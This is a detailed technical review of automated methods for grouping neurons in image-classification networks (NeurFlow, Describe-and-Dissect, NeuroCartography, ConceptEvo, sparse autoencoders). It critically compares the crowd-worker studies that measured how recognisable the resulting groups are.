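NeurFlow works on one class at a time. For "bee", it takes photographs that the network classifies as bees and cuts them into about 2,500 overlapping patches at full, half and quarter size. Small patches suit neurons that detect simple patterns, and large ones suit neurons that detect whole objects. NeurFlow defines a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate it most strongly.

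The program examines only some of the network's neurons. It starts at the output for "bee" and looks for the neurons in the layer below that most influence which patches activate that output. Trying every combination would take far too long, so it estimates each neuron's contribution. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 50 steps and measures at each step how sensitive the output is to a small change in that activation. It keeps the 16 neurons with the largest contributions, positive or negative, then repeats the search for each of them, layer by layer.

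Next, NeurFlow splits each neuron's 50 patches into clusters. It describes each patch by the average activation of every neuron in the preceding layer. It starts with each patch in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the clusters with the most similar activations. To choose how many clusters to keep, it uses the silhouette score, which compares a patch's average distance from the other patches in its cluster with its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. If those distances are 2 and 8, the patch scores (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. The program keeps the number of clusters with the best average score. It never tries fewer than two, so it splits the patches even when a neuron responds to only one thing.

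Cao and colleagues call the resulting clusters semantic groups. The program averages the activations over each semantic group, then clusters the semantic groups of all the selected neurons with the same merging method. It puts neurons A and B together if one of A's semantic groups lands in the same cluster as one of B's. It may also put A with neuron C because of a different semantic group. In a layer of ResNet50, another widely used image classifier, the method found three groups for "bee", which the researchers describe as pink petals, green background and the bee itself. A language model that accepts images can then label the groups without human help.

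Semantic groups partly solve the problem of the cat-and-car neuron, because the neuron can belong to several of them, which neither of the earlier methods allows. But all the patches come from one class. If that class is a breed of cat, hardly any of the patches will show cars, so the neuron's response to cars may never appear. The groups therefore divide up only what a neuron does for one class.

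Cao and colleagues also varied the number of patches per neuron from 30 to 190. On average, at least 14 of the 16 selected neurons were the same as those selected with 50 patches. This is good evidence that the selection is stable, but they did not make the same comparison for the groups built from those neurons. They tested their results mainly by switching neurons off and measuring what changed in the network, whereas NeuroCartography and ConceptEvo each had a large user study.

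*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) begins similarly, by clustering the patches that activate a neuron most strongly. It then uses CLIP to match each cluster with words from a fixed list, so a neuron can have several descriptions. CLIP is a model that places images and text in one space, which lets it measure how well a phrase fits an image.

### Grouping neurons by their descriptions

Once every neuron has a description, a program can group neurons by comparing these descriptions, without using activation maps. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) do this in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* with Describe-and-Dissect, a system they built mainly to describe single neurons.

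For each neuron, one model writes captions for the images and crops that activate it most strongly. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then writes five candidate descriptions of what the captions have in common. An image generator makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the system runs these through the network. It favours the candidate whose pictures activate the neuron most strongly, and also checks that the pictures resemble the original images.

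Bai and colleagues grouped neurons in a network that recognises land cover, such as crops and forest, in aerial photographs. For each pair of neurons, they used the part of CLIP that handles text to compare the candidate descriptions, and counted the pair as similar if the average score was at least 0.8 out of 1. Each neuron could belong to only one group.

Requiring a score of 0.8 is less strict than it sounds, because CLIP gives fairly high scores even to poor matches. In another test in the same paper, a rival method's descriptions scored 0.71 on average against the correct answers when measured with CLIP, but only 0.28 with a different text model. However, Describe-and-Dissect's own descriptions scored only 0.76 with CLIP, so to count as similar, two neurons' descriptions have to be closer to each other than the system's descriptions typically are to the correct answers.

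Larger groups tended to have clear descriptions, while neurons that matched no others had vaguer ones. The researchers then removed the unmatched neurons from one layer, where they made up half of the neurons. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.5%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 69.0%. The researchers retrained the final classification step after each removal, which probably made up for some of the loss. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the text groups reflect something about the neurons and not only the wording of their descriptions.

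The words that neurons share can be misleading, as in a second network, where the mostice common description had little to do with the network's task. The network classifies satellite images, but Bai and colleagues also ran everyday photographs through it to find images that activate its neurons. In one layer, 42% of the neurons had descriptions related to "fishing". Removing all of them left accuracy unchanged at 95.3%, while removing the 30% of neurons described as pink or purple reduced it to 24.3%. The "fishing" neurons may have responded to something in the everyday photographs that seldom matters in satellite images.

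### Four meanings of "the same concept"

The table sets out what each method treats as a match:

| Method | Two neurons belong together if | Neurons it can group | More than one group per neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCartography | they share top photographs and respond in nearly the same places on at least one | Same layer | No |
| ConceptEvo | shared top photographs bring them close together in the embedding | Any layer, network or stage of training | No |
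| NeurFlow | some of their top patches produce similar activations | Selected neurons for one class | Yes |
| Describe-and-Dissect | their descriptions have similar meanings | Any neurons with descriptions | No |

A neuron that detects dog faces and one that detects dog tails respond to many of the same photographs, so ConceptEvo might well group them. NeuroCartography would usually separate them, because the face and the tail are in different parts of the picture. NeurFlow would probably separate them too if their top patches are small, but it might not if the patches show whole dogs. The text method's grouping depends on whether the captions mention faces and tails or just dogs.

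The methods would probably produce different groupings for curve detectors with different orientations. NeuroCartography separated the ones its designers examined. The text method might keep them together, as Olah and colleagues did by hand, because a caption is more likely to include "curved lines" than the angle.

NeurFlow compares image patches by the activations they produce in the network, so it can treat two patches as similar even if they don't look alike to a person. Descriptions of neurons are closer to human categories, but they come from other models and may not capture what each neuron responds to.

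None of the four methods groups neurons by their connections, which is how Olah and colleagues recognised the boundary detectors in mixed3b. NeurFlow uses the effect of one neuron on another to choose which neurons to examine, but then groups them by their patches. Such software could easily group a boundary detector with the curve detectors, and a participant who saw only the example patches would have little reason to object.

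## How well do people recognise automated groups compared with hand-picked ones?

People recognise both kinds of group far better than chance, and do somewhat better with the hand-picked ones. This is based on two experiments, one for NeuroCartography and one for ConceptEvo, in which crowd workers judged automated and hand-picked groups in the same test. On one measure they did almost as well with the automated groups, but on another they made almost twice as many mistakes with them.

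### The NeuroCartography experiment

Park and colleagues built 99 sets of six neurons from InceptionV1. In 43% of the sets, five neurons came from a group that NeuroCartography had formed, and in another 43%, five came from a hand-picked group. The sixth neuron in each of these sets was the intruder. The other 14% of sets had six random neurons.

The researchers divided the sets into nine questionnaires of 11 and recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers were paid $1 per questionnaire and took seven minutes on average to complete it. They therefore spent about 38 seconds on each set, including the time to type a name for the group, so the scores reflect a quick look at the example patches. In total, 244 workers gave 3,374 judgements.

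According to the instructions, each set contained either only random patches or a group of three to five related neurons. Workers knew that selecting all six was never right, but they didn't know that every real group had exactly five members. A worker who selected only the three most similar neurons had followed the instructions but still lost points for missing the other two.

A group needs at least five neurons to fill a set, so smaller groups, such as the four watermark neurons in layer mixed5b, could not be used. Park and colleagues don't explain how they chose among the groups that were large enough. They also don't say who picked the hand-picked groups or by what rule, so the hand-picked groups may well be people's clearest examples.

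### Scoring an invented set

Suppose neurons A to E all respond to car wheels, and the intruder, F, responds to clock faces. One worker selects A, B, C and F and names the group "wheels". That makes three true positives (A, B and C), two false negatives (D and E) and one false positive (F).

Now suppose ten workers judge the set. Two of them see no group. The other eight select between three and five neurons each, with these totals:

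| Neuron | Workers who selected it, of the eight who saw a group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.00 |
| B | 8 | 1.00 |
| C | 7 | 0.88 |
| D | 6 | 0.75 |
| E | 2 | 0.25 |
| F (intruder) | 3 | 0.38 |

Three of the ten workers selected the intruder, so the false-positive rate is 30%. The AUC uses the scores in the last column. There are five pairs of member and intruder, and the member scores higher in four of them, all except E against F. The AUC is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. (In the experiment, one curve covers all the sets of one kind, so it also compares members of one set with intruders from another.)

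The two workers who saw no group count towards the false-positive rate but not the AUC. If 90 more workers looked at the set and also saw no group, the false-positive rate would fall from 30% to 3% and the AUC would stay at 0.8, even though only 8 of the 100 workers would have recognised the group.

So neither score measures how many people recognised a group at all, and Park and colleagues don't report how many workers saw no group in the hand-picked or the automated sets. If more workers saw no group in the automated sets, the AUC would not reflect it. The researchers also don't report a separate false-negative rate, although their design allows for one.

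### How large was the gap?

The table gives the results, with margins of error written as intervals. For label agreement, the reference value is the average similarity between names that workers gave to different sets.

| Measure | Hand-picked groups | Automated groups | Reference value | Do the intervals for the two kinds overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 6.1% (4.9 to 7.3) | 11.8% (10.1 to 13.5) | 30.6% (27.5 to 33.7), random sets | No |
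| AUC | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01) | 0.91 (0.87 to 0.95) | 0.50, chance | Yes, from 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Label agreement | 0.59 (0.54 to 0.64) | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.56) | 0.301 (0.298 to 0.304), different sets | Yes, from 0.54 to 0.56 |

An AUC above 1 is impossible, so the 1.01 is presumably a side effect of using the same margin in both directions.

Workers included the intruder about one time in 16 with hand-picked groups and one time in 8 with automated groups. The AUC was 0.97 for hand-picked groups and 0.91 for automated ones, which means that an intruder tied with or beat a member in about 3% and 9% of pairs, respectively. Park and colleagues conclude that their groups are nearly as interpretable as hand-picked ones. This is a fair reading of the AUC, but it is generous given that the false-positive rate was about twice as high for automated groups.

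Two results can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, because the margin of the difference is smaller than the two margins added together. If the results are independent, it is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. The difference is then 0.06 with a margin of about 0.057 for the AUC, and 0.08 with a margin of about 0.07 for label agreement. Both intervals only just exclude zero, and rounding in the published figures could change that for the AUC. The difference in false-positive rates is much clearer, at 5.7 percentage points with a margin of about 2.1.

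The difference is probably less clear than it looks, though. About 1,450 of the 3,374 judgements concerned hand-picked sets, and about as many concerned automated ones. If every judgement were independent, the margins would be 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points, exactly as published. This match also suggests that the false-positive rate, unlike the AUC, includes workers who saw no group. But the judgements aren't independent, because each set received about 34 of them. If an intruder happens to resemble a group, many of those workers will make the same mistake.

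If all 34 workers included the intruder in one of the 43 automated sets, that set alone would add about 2.3 percentage points to the error rate. Two or three such sets would account for the whole gap between automated and hand-picked groups. The published averages would also fit extra mistakes spread evenly over the automated sets. If a few sets caused the gap, most automated groups would be as good as hand-picked ones, and the few exceptions would be bad groups or have had an intruder that happened to fit. If the mistakes were spread evenly, automated groups would be slightly harder to read in general.

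The AUC uses one score per neuron, so it is based on only about 43 intruders of each kind. This is probably part of why its margins are wide enough to overlap.

The hand-picked groups did better on all three measures. The measures aren't independent, because they come from the same workers looking at the same sets, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### What the random sets can and can't show

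The false-positive rate for the random sets was 30.6%. Park and colleagues take this as a sign of how easily people find patterns where there are none, which is a sound reading. They also point out that both kinds of group did significantly better, but that comparison is between two rather different tasks.

A random set has six wrong neurons to select, while a set with a real group has one. A worker looking at a real group can also compare the intruder with five similar neurons, which makes it stand out. A random set allows no such comparison, and the only right answer is to select nothing.

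The 30.6% could also mean two things. If it is the share of all the neurons shown that workers selected, the average worker selected 1.8 of the six. Workers who saw a group were supposed to select three to five, so between 37% and 61% of workers would have seen a group that wasn't there. If it is the share of workers who selected anything at all, 31% did.

Under either reading, 30.6% isn't what a guesser would score on a set with a real group. Someone who assumes there is a group and picks three neurons at random will include the intruder half the time, and someone who picks five will include it five times out of six. Someone who always answers "no group" will never include it. The sets also made people more likely to see groups, since 86% of them contained one. The AUC's 0.5 is a better reference point for chance, although it comes from theory and not from the random sets. Park and colleagues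 left the random sets out of the AUC because they have no members to find.

### The ConceptEvo experiment

The ConceptEvo team ran a similar test two years later with 260 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged nine sets of six neurons, again with one random intruder in each, and saw nine example patches for every neuron.

Of the four kinds of set, one used hand-picked groups and three used automated groups. The program drew the automated groups from the base model, a network called VGG16; from VGG16 at different stages of training; or from different networks at different stages. The last two kinds are harder for the program, because it only estimates where their neurons belong in its shared space. They may be harder for people too, since early in training many neurons have not yet specialised. One neuron in the study first responded to dark backgrounds, later to circles around dark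 eyes, and finally to heads with a dark eye.

Groups from the base model reached an AUC of 0.90, and groups from different networks and stages reached 0.86. Intruders scored at least as high as members in about 10% of pairs in the first case and 14% in the second. The drop is small for a much harder task, which is good evidence that the shared space puts similar neurons from different networks near each other. However, the team gives no margins of error, so part of the drop could be due to chance.

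The written results include no AUC for the hand-picked groups, and no false-positive rates, so the names people gave are the only basis for comparing the two kinds of group numerically.

The similar scores for ConceptEvo (0.90) and NeuroCartography (0.91) don't show that the two methods work equally well, because the studies used different networks and gave workers different instructions. NeuroCartography's workers knew that at least one of the six neurons didn't belong. ConceptEvo's workers weren't told about possible intruders and could select as many neurons as seemed similar. People who expect all six to match may well be more willing to include a doubtful one. ConceptEvo also didn't test sets of six random neurons, so we don't know how often its workers would have seen a group among neurons picked at random.

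### Did people give the groups the same names?

Workers also typed a short description of each group they selected. Both teams compared these descriptions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns phrases into lists of numbers, with similar lists for phrases of similar meaning. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A count of shared words would find no similarity between "dots" and "round objects".

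For each set, the researchers compared every pair of names and averaged the results. If three people write "wheels", "car wheels" and "tyres", there are three pairs. The researchers then averaged over all sets of one kind to get that kind's label agreement.

The score needs a baseline because even unrelated names are somewhat similar. Short descriptions of pictures tend to resemble each other. In the NeuroCartography experiment, names for different sets had an average similarity of 0.301. For ConceptEvo, the average over all the names was 0.28.

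In NeuroCartography, the automated groups get about 72% of the way from the baseline to the hand-picked ones, calculated as (0.51 − 0.301)/(0.59 − 0.301), or 0.209/0.289. For ConceptEvo's base model, the figure is about 69%, from (0.40 − 0.28)/(0.455 − 0.28).

| Experiment | Groups | Label agreement | Distance from baseline to hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCartography | Hand-picked | 0.59 | 100% |
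| NeuroCartography | Automated | 0.51 | 72% |
| ConceptEvo | Hand-picked | 0.455 | 100% |
| ConceptEvo | Automated, base model | 0.40 | 69% |
| ConceptEvo | Automated, same network at different stages | 0.40 | 69% |
| ConceptEvo | Automated, different networks and stages | 0.38 | 57% |

The 72% and 69% are less precise than their closeness suggests. With NeuroCartography's margins of error, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to about 95%, and ConceptEvo gives no margins. In both experiments, hand-picked groups scored highest, automated groups came some way behind, and both were clearly above the baseline.

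Agreement on names for hand-picked groups was 0.59 in NeuroCartography's experiment and 0.455 in ConceptEvo's. That difference is larger than the gap between hand-picked and automated groups in either experiment, and ConceptEvo's hand-picked groups scored lower than NeuroCartography's automated ones. Perhaps the neurons of VGG16 are harder to name, or the ConceptEvo team picked less obvious groups, or the workers wrote in a different style. A label score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for hand-picked groups in the same experiment.

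Only people who recognised a group could name it, so these scores, like the AUC, don't account for the people who didn't recognise it. A group that only five of 40 people recognise can still get a high label score if those five use similar words.

People also gave different names to the hand-picked groups, as they did in the bird study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues. Some of the disagreement over automated groups therefore comes from ordinary variety in how people describe pictures. The part that could be attributed to the software is the difference between automated and hand-picked groups, which was 0.08 in one experiment and about 0.055 in the other.

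### Totals that don't add up

In the NeuroCartography experiment, an average of 42 workers completed each questionnaire. Nine questionnaires of 11 sets would then give 42 × 99, or 4,158 judgements. The published total is 3,374, about a fifth less. The total isn't a multiple of 11 either, so it can't consist only of complete questionnaires. (The 244 workers are easier to explain. Nine times 42 is 378 completed questionnaires, so many people must have filled in more than one.)

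ConceptEvo's figures have a similar problem. If 260 people each judged nine sets, they made 2,340 judgements of sets, or 14,040 decisions about single neurons. The team reports 10,950 "individual classification tasks", which matches neither figure. If each task was a decision about one neuron, the reported total covers 1,825 sets, or 78% of the expected number.

The most likely explanation is that both teams discarded some answers, for example from careless workers, but neither mentions doing so. Removing people who clicked at random would make the scores more accurate, while removing people who saw no group would make the groups look easier to recognise than they were. If each team applied the same rule to both kinds of group, the same kind would probably still score higher, though the size of the gap might change.

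### Equally recognisable groups can have different members

Suppose a layer has ten neurons that respond to dog faces. A curator picks five of them and the software groups the other five. Workers would probably recognise the two groups equally well, and both groups might get an AUC near 1, even though they have no neurons in common.

Both experiments measure how easily people recognise each kind of group, not whether software and curators group the same neurons together. To test that, the researchers would have had to give both the same layer and compare the resulting groups. They could have used the bird study's pairing method, counting shared neurons instead of shared image regions. For example, if a curator's dog-face group has eight neurons, the software's has ten, and six are in both, the two agree on six of the 12 neurons that either included.

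The crowd test also doesn't measure whether a group is complete. Workers saw five members and one random outsider, so they couldn't point out other neurons that belonged in the group. If the software found only half of the dog-face neurons in a layer, or split them into two groups of five for no good reason, the scores would be the same. When a group had many more than five members, the workers judged only a sample of it.

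Outside the crowd test, there is a little evidence that software and curators disagree about which members belong in a group. NeuroCartography splits curve detectors by orientation, while Olah and colleagues keep them together. A recognition score wouldn't show this disagreement, because workers might well recognise either version. Five detectors of the same curve look alike, and so do five detectors of different curves.

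Park and colleagues also used their system to look for curve detectors beyond the group they started from. They took a group in an intermediate layer of mixed3b that responds to a curve of one orientation, set every value in its activation maps to 1, and ran the rest of the network from there without a photograph. The neurons that responded included curve detectors in several layers. They report finding more curve detectors than the earlier manual work had, but they don't count how many neurons appear in both lists.

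A recognisable group may be enough for someone who wants an overview of a network, even if a few neurons are missing, but not for someone who wants to know how the network works. Cao and colleagues suspect that a network can't reliably tell from one polysemantic neuron whether a concept is present, so it relies on groups. If they are right, there is a fact about which neurons work together, and two different groups can't both be the complete answer, even if people recognise them equally well.

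### Later methods and vision transformers

In some later work, language models do part of what the crowd workers did, such as naming NeurFlow's groups. Bai and colleagues gave GPT a single example and had it sort the descriptions of neurons in one layer into six kinds of land cover. It assigned no neurons to shrubland or water, which the researchers attributed to biases in the data or similarities between the classes. Labels like these save a lot of work, but they don't show that people would see the pattern. They also can't replace the label agreement of 2021 and 2023, which measured whether different people independently chose similar names.

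The two crowd experiments also did not test vision transformers. NeuroCartography's groups came from InceptionV1, and the networks in the ConceptEvo study were all convolutional. The closest to a transformer was ConvNeXt, whose design borrows ideas from transformers, but ConceptEvo doesn't report scores for each network.

The usual measures of how similar two models are inside produce a single number. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) add a step that finds concepts in transformers, to show which ones the models share and which they don't. This comes closer to a test of membership than the crowd experiments do, because it checks whether two sources arrive at the same concepts. But both sources are models, and two transformers could agree on a concept that no person would recognise. A crowd test would be needed to check whether people recognise the shared concepts.

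## Where do automated neuron groups fall short, and why?

Crowd workers made more mistakes with automated groups than with hand-picked ones, but their scores don't show what was wrong with the groups. Some faults follow directly from the programs' rules. A group can also look faulty because the curators had a different idea of what counts as one concept. Part of the gap in mistakes may come from how the researchers chose groups for the test.

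### Curve detectors: one family or ten groups?

Experts treat the ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b as one family, but NeuroCartography's second stage separates them. Each detector responds most to a curve of one orientation, such as the top of an arch, and less as the curve turns away from that orientation. According to *Curve Detectors*, many of the photographs that activate neuron 379 most strongly show clocks. A clock's rim contains curves of every orientation, so one photograph can activate all ten neurons, but each responds at a different point on the rim. The shared photographs probably explain why the neurons pass the first stage together.

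A rough calculation helps explain the split. Suppose the ten detectors are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, and each responds to the part of a circular rim within 45 degrees of its own orientation. Neuron 379's response, for example, is near zero for some curves about 45 degrees off. Two neighbours then share 54 degrees of the rim and together cover 126, so their overlap is 54/126, or 0.43. The second-stage formula gives them less than a 1% chance of a match on at least one of 100 such photographs.

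If the layer had twenty evenly spaced detectors, neighbours would overlap by 0.67 and have a 99% chance of a match. A chain of matches could then join the whole ring into one group. So the grouping depends on how closely the curve detectors are spaced, which has little to do with whether they detect the same concept.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, give good reasons for treating curve detectors as one group. Rotating an image that activates one curve detector makes the others respond in turn, and the next layer combines curves of different orientations into detectors for whole circles. But they also report that a curve detector in the next layer gets a positive signal from the earlier detector with the same orientation and a negative signal from the one with the opposite orientation. Merging those two earlier detectors would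 therefore combine neurons with opposite effects.

So I would not call the split an error, and it even suits some purposes better. Someone shrinking a network by removing near-duplicates could perhaps delete one of two dog-face neurons, but deleting a curve detector leaves a gap in the orientations the network detects. For someone who wants an overview of the layer, though, ten separate groups hide an obvious pattern. NeuroCartography could have served both users by showing the small groups nested inside the larger first-stage group.

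The boundaries experts draw between groups are not always clear either. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation, and a curator could sort them by either. Neuron 406 in mixed4a looks like another curve detector, but it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. *Curve Detectors* classifies it as a detector of tilted circles but describes this as a judgement call.

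### Patterns that occur together

Automated grouping can also make the opposite mistake and merge neurons that respond to different things in the same photographs, such as cars and roads. NeuroCartography's second stage prevents this as long as the two things stay in separate parts of the picture. But a match on one photograph is enough to merge two neurons, so a single close-up can cause the mistake. If a dog's face fills the frame, a neuron for faces and a neuron for fur may respond at nearly all the same positions.

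The risk is greater in deeper layers, where the maps are coarser. In mixed5b they are only 7 × 7 for a photograph of the standard size, so a wheel and the road under it can fall in the same square. The program could require a match on several photographs, but it would then split more groups that people would keep together. Park and colleagues don't report how many mixed groups the program accepts.

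ConceptEvo does not check where in an image a neuron responds. When Park and colleagues used it to study the class "bow tie", they were surprised by how many of the important neurons had come to respond to hands, necks and faces. They then found that over 70% of the photographs showed a person wearing the tie. A program that compares neurons only by their top photographs has little basis for separating a neuron for ties from a neuron for necks.

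Watermarks are much easier to separate. They appear on pictures of almost anything, so watermark neurons often respond together but don't regularly respond with any others. NeuroCartography's embedding places them far from all other neurons.

### Neurons that belong in two groups

Any method that puts each neuron in only one group handles neuron 55 in mixed4e poorly, because that neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroCartography can't separate these responses.

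Suppose half of the neuron's top 200 photographs show cats and half show cars. It could share up to 100 photographs with a cat neuron and another 100 with a car neuron. Sharing about 26 is enough for an even chance of passing the first stage. In the second stage, it could match the cat neuron on a photograph of a cat and the car neuron on a photograph of a car. The program must then either ignore one of the matches or put the cat and car neurons in the same group. Park and colleagues don't report which group, if any, the program put neuron 55 in.

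ConceptEvo's embedding at least records that such a neuron lies between two concepts, but the clustering step then discards this information.

Curators have the same problem, because they also sort whole neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the hand-sorted layers with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions in a layer's activations. It rewrites the activations x at one position of an image as

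x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant, d_i is a dictionary element and f_i is how strongly that element is present. A penalty on the f_i keeps most of them at zero, so each position uses only a few elements. For mixed3b, the dictionary had eight times as many elements as there were neurons in the part of the layer that Gorton studied.

The autoencoder separated several neurons into simpler parts. Neuron 44 in the second layer, which the experts had been unable to categorise, turned out to contribute to elements for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder mainly divided it into three elements: one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a flaw in the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose,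 the double element weakened and the two single ones grew stronger, which fits the suspicion. Each single element could then join a group of its own. (Whether people find such elements easier to read than neurons is a separate question.)

The autoencoder also extended the curve detectors, the best-known family of neurons grouped by hand. The ten neurons in this family leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. Gorton drew artificial curves at many orientations and sizes and measured how each element of the autoencoder responded. Some elements closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in the gaps. The curators had missed the curves in the gaps because no single neuron detects them.

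The autoencoder found new curve detectors, but a person recognised that they belonged with the old ones. This is good evidence that the family was incomplete, though it doesn't show how well software can recover hand-made families in general. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its results as examples, not a systematic test.

### Building rotation into the rule

Software also did the grouping in a second study, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), which trained a dictionary on 32 versions of each photograph (16 rotations and their mirror images). The program had to predict the activations for all 32 versions from the activations for the original photograph. Each dictionary element therefore records how the layer's response changes as the picture turns.

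With only four quarter turns, the record for an upward curve might read up, right, down, left, as one curve detector takes over from another. The record for a rightward curve would read right, down, left, up. The two lists disagree at every place, but they match exactly if one slides the second along by one. Gorton's program tries all 32 rotations and reflections and keeps the best match:

S_ij = max over g of cos(f_i, g(f_j))

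Here f_i and f_j are the records of two elements, and g rearranges a record the way a rotation or reflection would. Two curve detectors with different orientations can therefore count as nearly identical, although NeuroCartography would separate them.

Gorton used these similarities to draw a two-dimensional map of mixed3b. The elements formed distinct clusters that largely matched the hand-made families. A similar map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed some order within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less clear.

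The study shows that software can reproduce much of the experts' sorting once it has a rule close to theirs. It is weaker evidence that the families are natural divisions of the network, because Gorton built in the idea that rotated copies belong together. Gorton also judged the match by looking at a map, without counting how many elements landed in the expected family. The two maps used different measures of similarity, since Gorton compared the ordinary autoencoder's elements without rotating them. Gorton describes a way to add rotation to that comparison but gives no results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new training and how much from the new measure.

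Neither study labels the elements automatically. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) leaves an automated account of the whole network to future work.

### Settings chosen by eye

Park and colleagues chose NeuroCartography's band lengths partly by how coherent the example patches looked, which is also what the crowd workers judged. For an even chance of a match in the second stage, two neurons need an overlap of about 0.02 at the shortest band length tried, 0.59 at the chosen length and 0.77 at the longest.

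The setting may even be why the curve detectors were split up. With bands of eight entries, neighbours that overlap by 0.43 would have about a 90% chance of a match, and most of the family would probably have stayed together. Someone judged by eye which groups looked best, and that judgement helped determine whether the software's groups matched the experts'.

NeuroCartography similarly kept the embedding settings that gave good visual results, and ConceptEvo kept those that made neighbouring neurons strongly coherent. The choice of settings matters more for ConceptEvo, because it forms its groups from the embedding.

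The crowd scored groups made with settings that the software's designers already liked. This tuning was mild, because thousands of neurons share the same few settings, which can't be adjusted to fix each bad group. Still, the designers could have chosen the settings on some layers and tested the groups on others. The automated groups might do somewhat worse on a new network without that tuning.

### Do curators have an easier job?

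Hand-picked groups have an advantage because a curator can choose five obvious wheel detectors and ignore the rest of the layer, while a program has to process every neuron in it. NeuroCartography can leave a neuron on its own if no other neuron matches it, but it can't discard a group that looks confusing.

A minority of unclear groups could account for the whole gap in false-positive rates between the software's groups and the curators'. Suppose workers include the intruder 6% of the time with clear groups and 25% of the time with unclear ones. If 70% of the software's groups are clear and 30% are unclear, its average is 11.7%, almost exactly the rate in the NeuroCartography experiment. The software's clear groups would then be as good as the curators'. These proportions are invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

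*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much easier single neurons are to understand when researchers have picked them as especially interpretable. Ten participants saw images that showed what a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the example images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic. They did only slightly better on the hand-picked neurons than on random ones, and the difference was not significant with either photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18).

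So the curators' advantage may be smaller than it seems, but the experiment can't show whether that is true for groups. With ten participants and scores already near the top, a modest difference would be easy to miss. The task also doesn't penalise a neuron like number 55, because someone who sees both cats and cars among the examples can correctly choose a new photograph of a car, even though the neuron would be confusing in a group. Curators assembling a group also look for neurons that resemble each other, not just clear ones.

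A fairer comparison would start with one layer, such as mixed3b, which has 480 neurons. Curators and software would each sort all 480 and could leave some ungrouped. If the curators grouped 300 neurons and the software 450, the researchers would compare scores at equal coverage, for example by keeping only the software's highest-confidence groups, up to a total of 300 neurons. Otherwise, whichever side left out more of the difficult neurons would have an advantage.

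Group size also matters, because five neurons drawn from a group of 40 dog detectors will usually look less alike than the five members of a small group for dog noses, even if both groups are sensible. The researchers would therefore compare groups of similar size. They would also draw intruders from the same layer, because a simple texture from an early layer is easy to spot among dog faces. Someone other than the software's designers would choose which groups to show, ideally at random.

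## What does a good score in these tests prove?

Choosing the groups fairly would not settle what a high score means, because a task can only expose the mistakes it gives people a chance to make. The studies use three tasks:

| Task | What the participant does | Score from guessing | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the intruder (Chang and colleagues) | Picks the odd one out of six | 17% | A member that fits worse than the intruder | Participants who see no pattern, since they must still pick something |
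| Choosing the members (NeuroCartography, ConceptEvo) | Selects the neurons that belong together | Depends on how many they select | Outsiders included, members left out | Neurons that belong in the group but aren't in the set |
| Choosing the image (Borowski and colleagues) | Picks which of two new photographs activates a neuron more | 50% | Example images that don't help people predict the neuron's response | Neurons placed in the wrong group |

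### Predicting how a neuron responds to new photographs

In the two group tasks, the software or the curator decided the right answer. The image-choice task instead uses a measurement of which of the two photographs activates the neuron more, so someone who has imagined a pattern will be right only about half the time.

Borowski and colleagues showed the nine photographs that activated the neuron most on one side of the screen, the nine that activated it least on the other, and the two new photographs in between. Without any examples, participants scored close to chance, so they couldn't work out the answer from the new photographs alone. A single strongly activating example raised the score to 73%, and nine of each kind raised it to about 91%. People with experience of image networks did no better than people without it, which is reassuring for studies that rely on crowd workers.

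The 92% in their main experiment is a little less impressive than it sounds. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it on 84% of trials and guessed correctly on another 8%. They could also be right without knowing what the neuron detects, by rejecting a photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. Three participants said that those examples were important to their decisions. Colin and colleagues identified another shortcut, matching the general subject of the photographs.

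Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same task on 767 neurons from nine networks, including two vision transformers. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about a million to 400 million images. Participants scored around 80% on all nine networks when the examples were real photographs, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The researchers had reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret, since a network with more neurons has less need to store several patterns in one neuron.

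Over 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 answers, but only about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The checks excluded workers who failed practice questions or obvious test questions, answered too fast or too slowly, or took part more than once. The two group experiments are missing about a fifth of their answers, which is a small share by comparison.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same examples but replaced the test photographs, which had been the most extreme in ImageNet, with ones from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and fell nearly to chance when the examples were synthetic images. Neurons that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy. So the 80% score mostly measures how well people can predict a neuron's response to the few photographs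 it responds to most and least.

### Replacing the participants with a program

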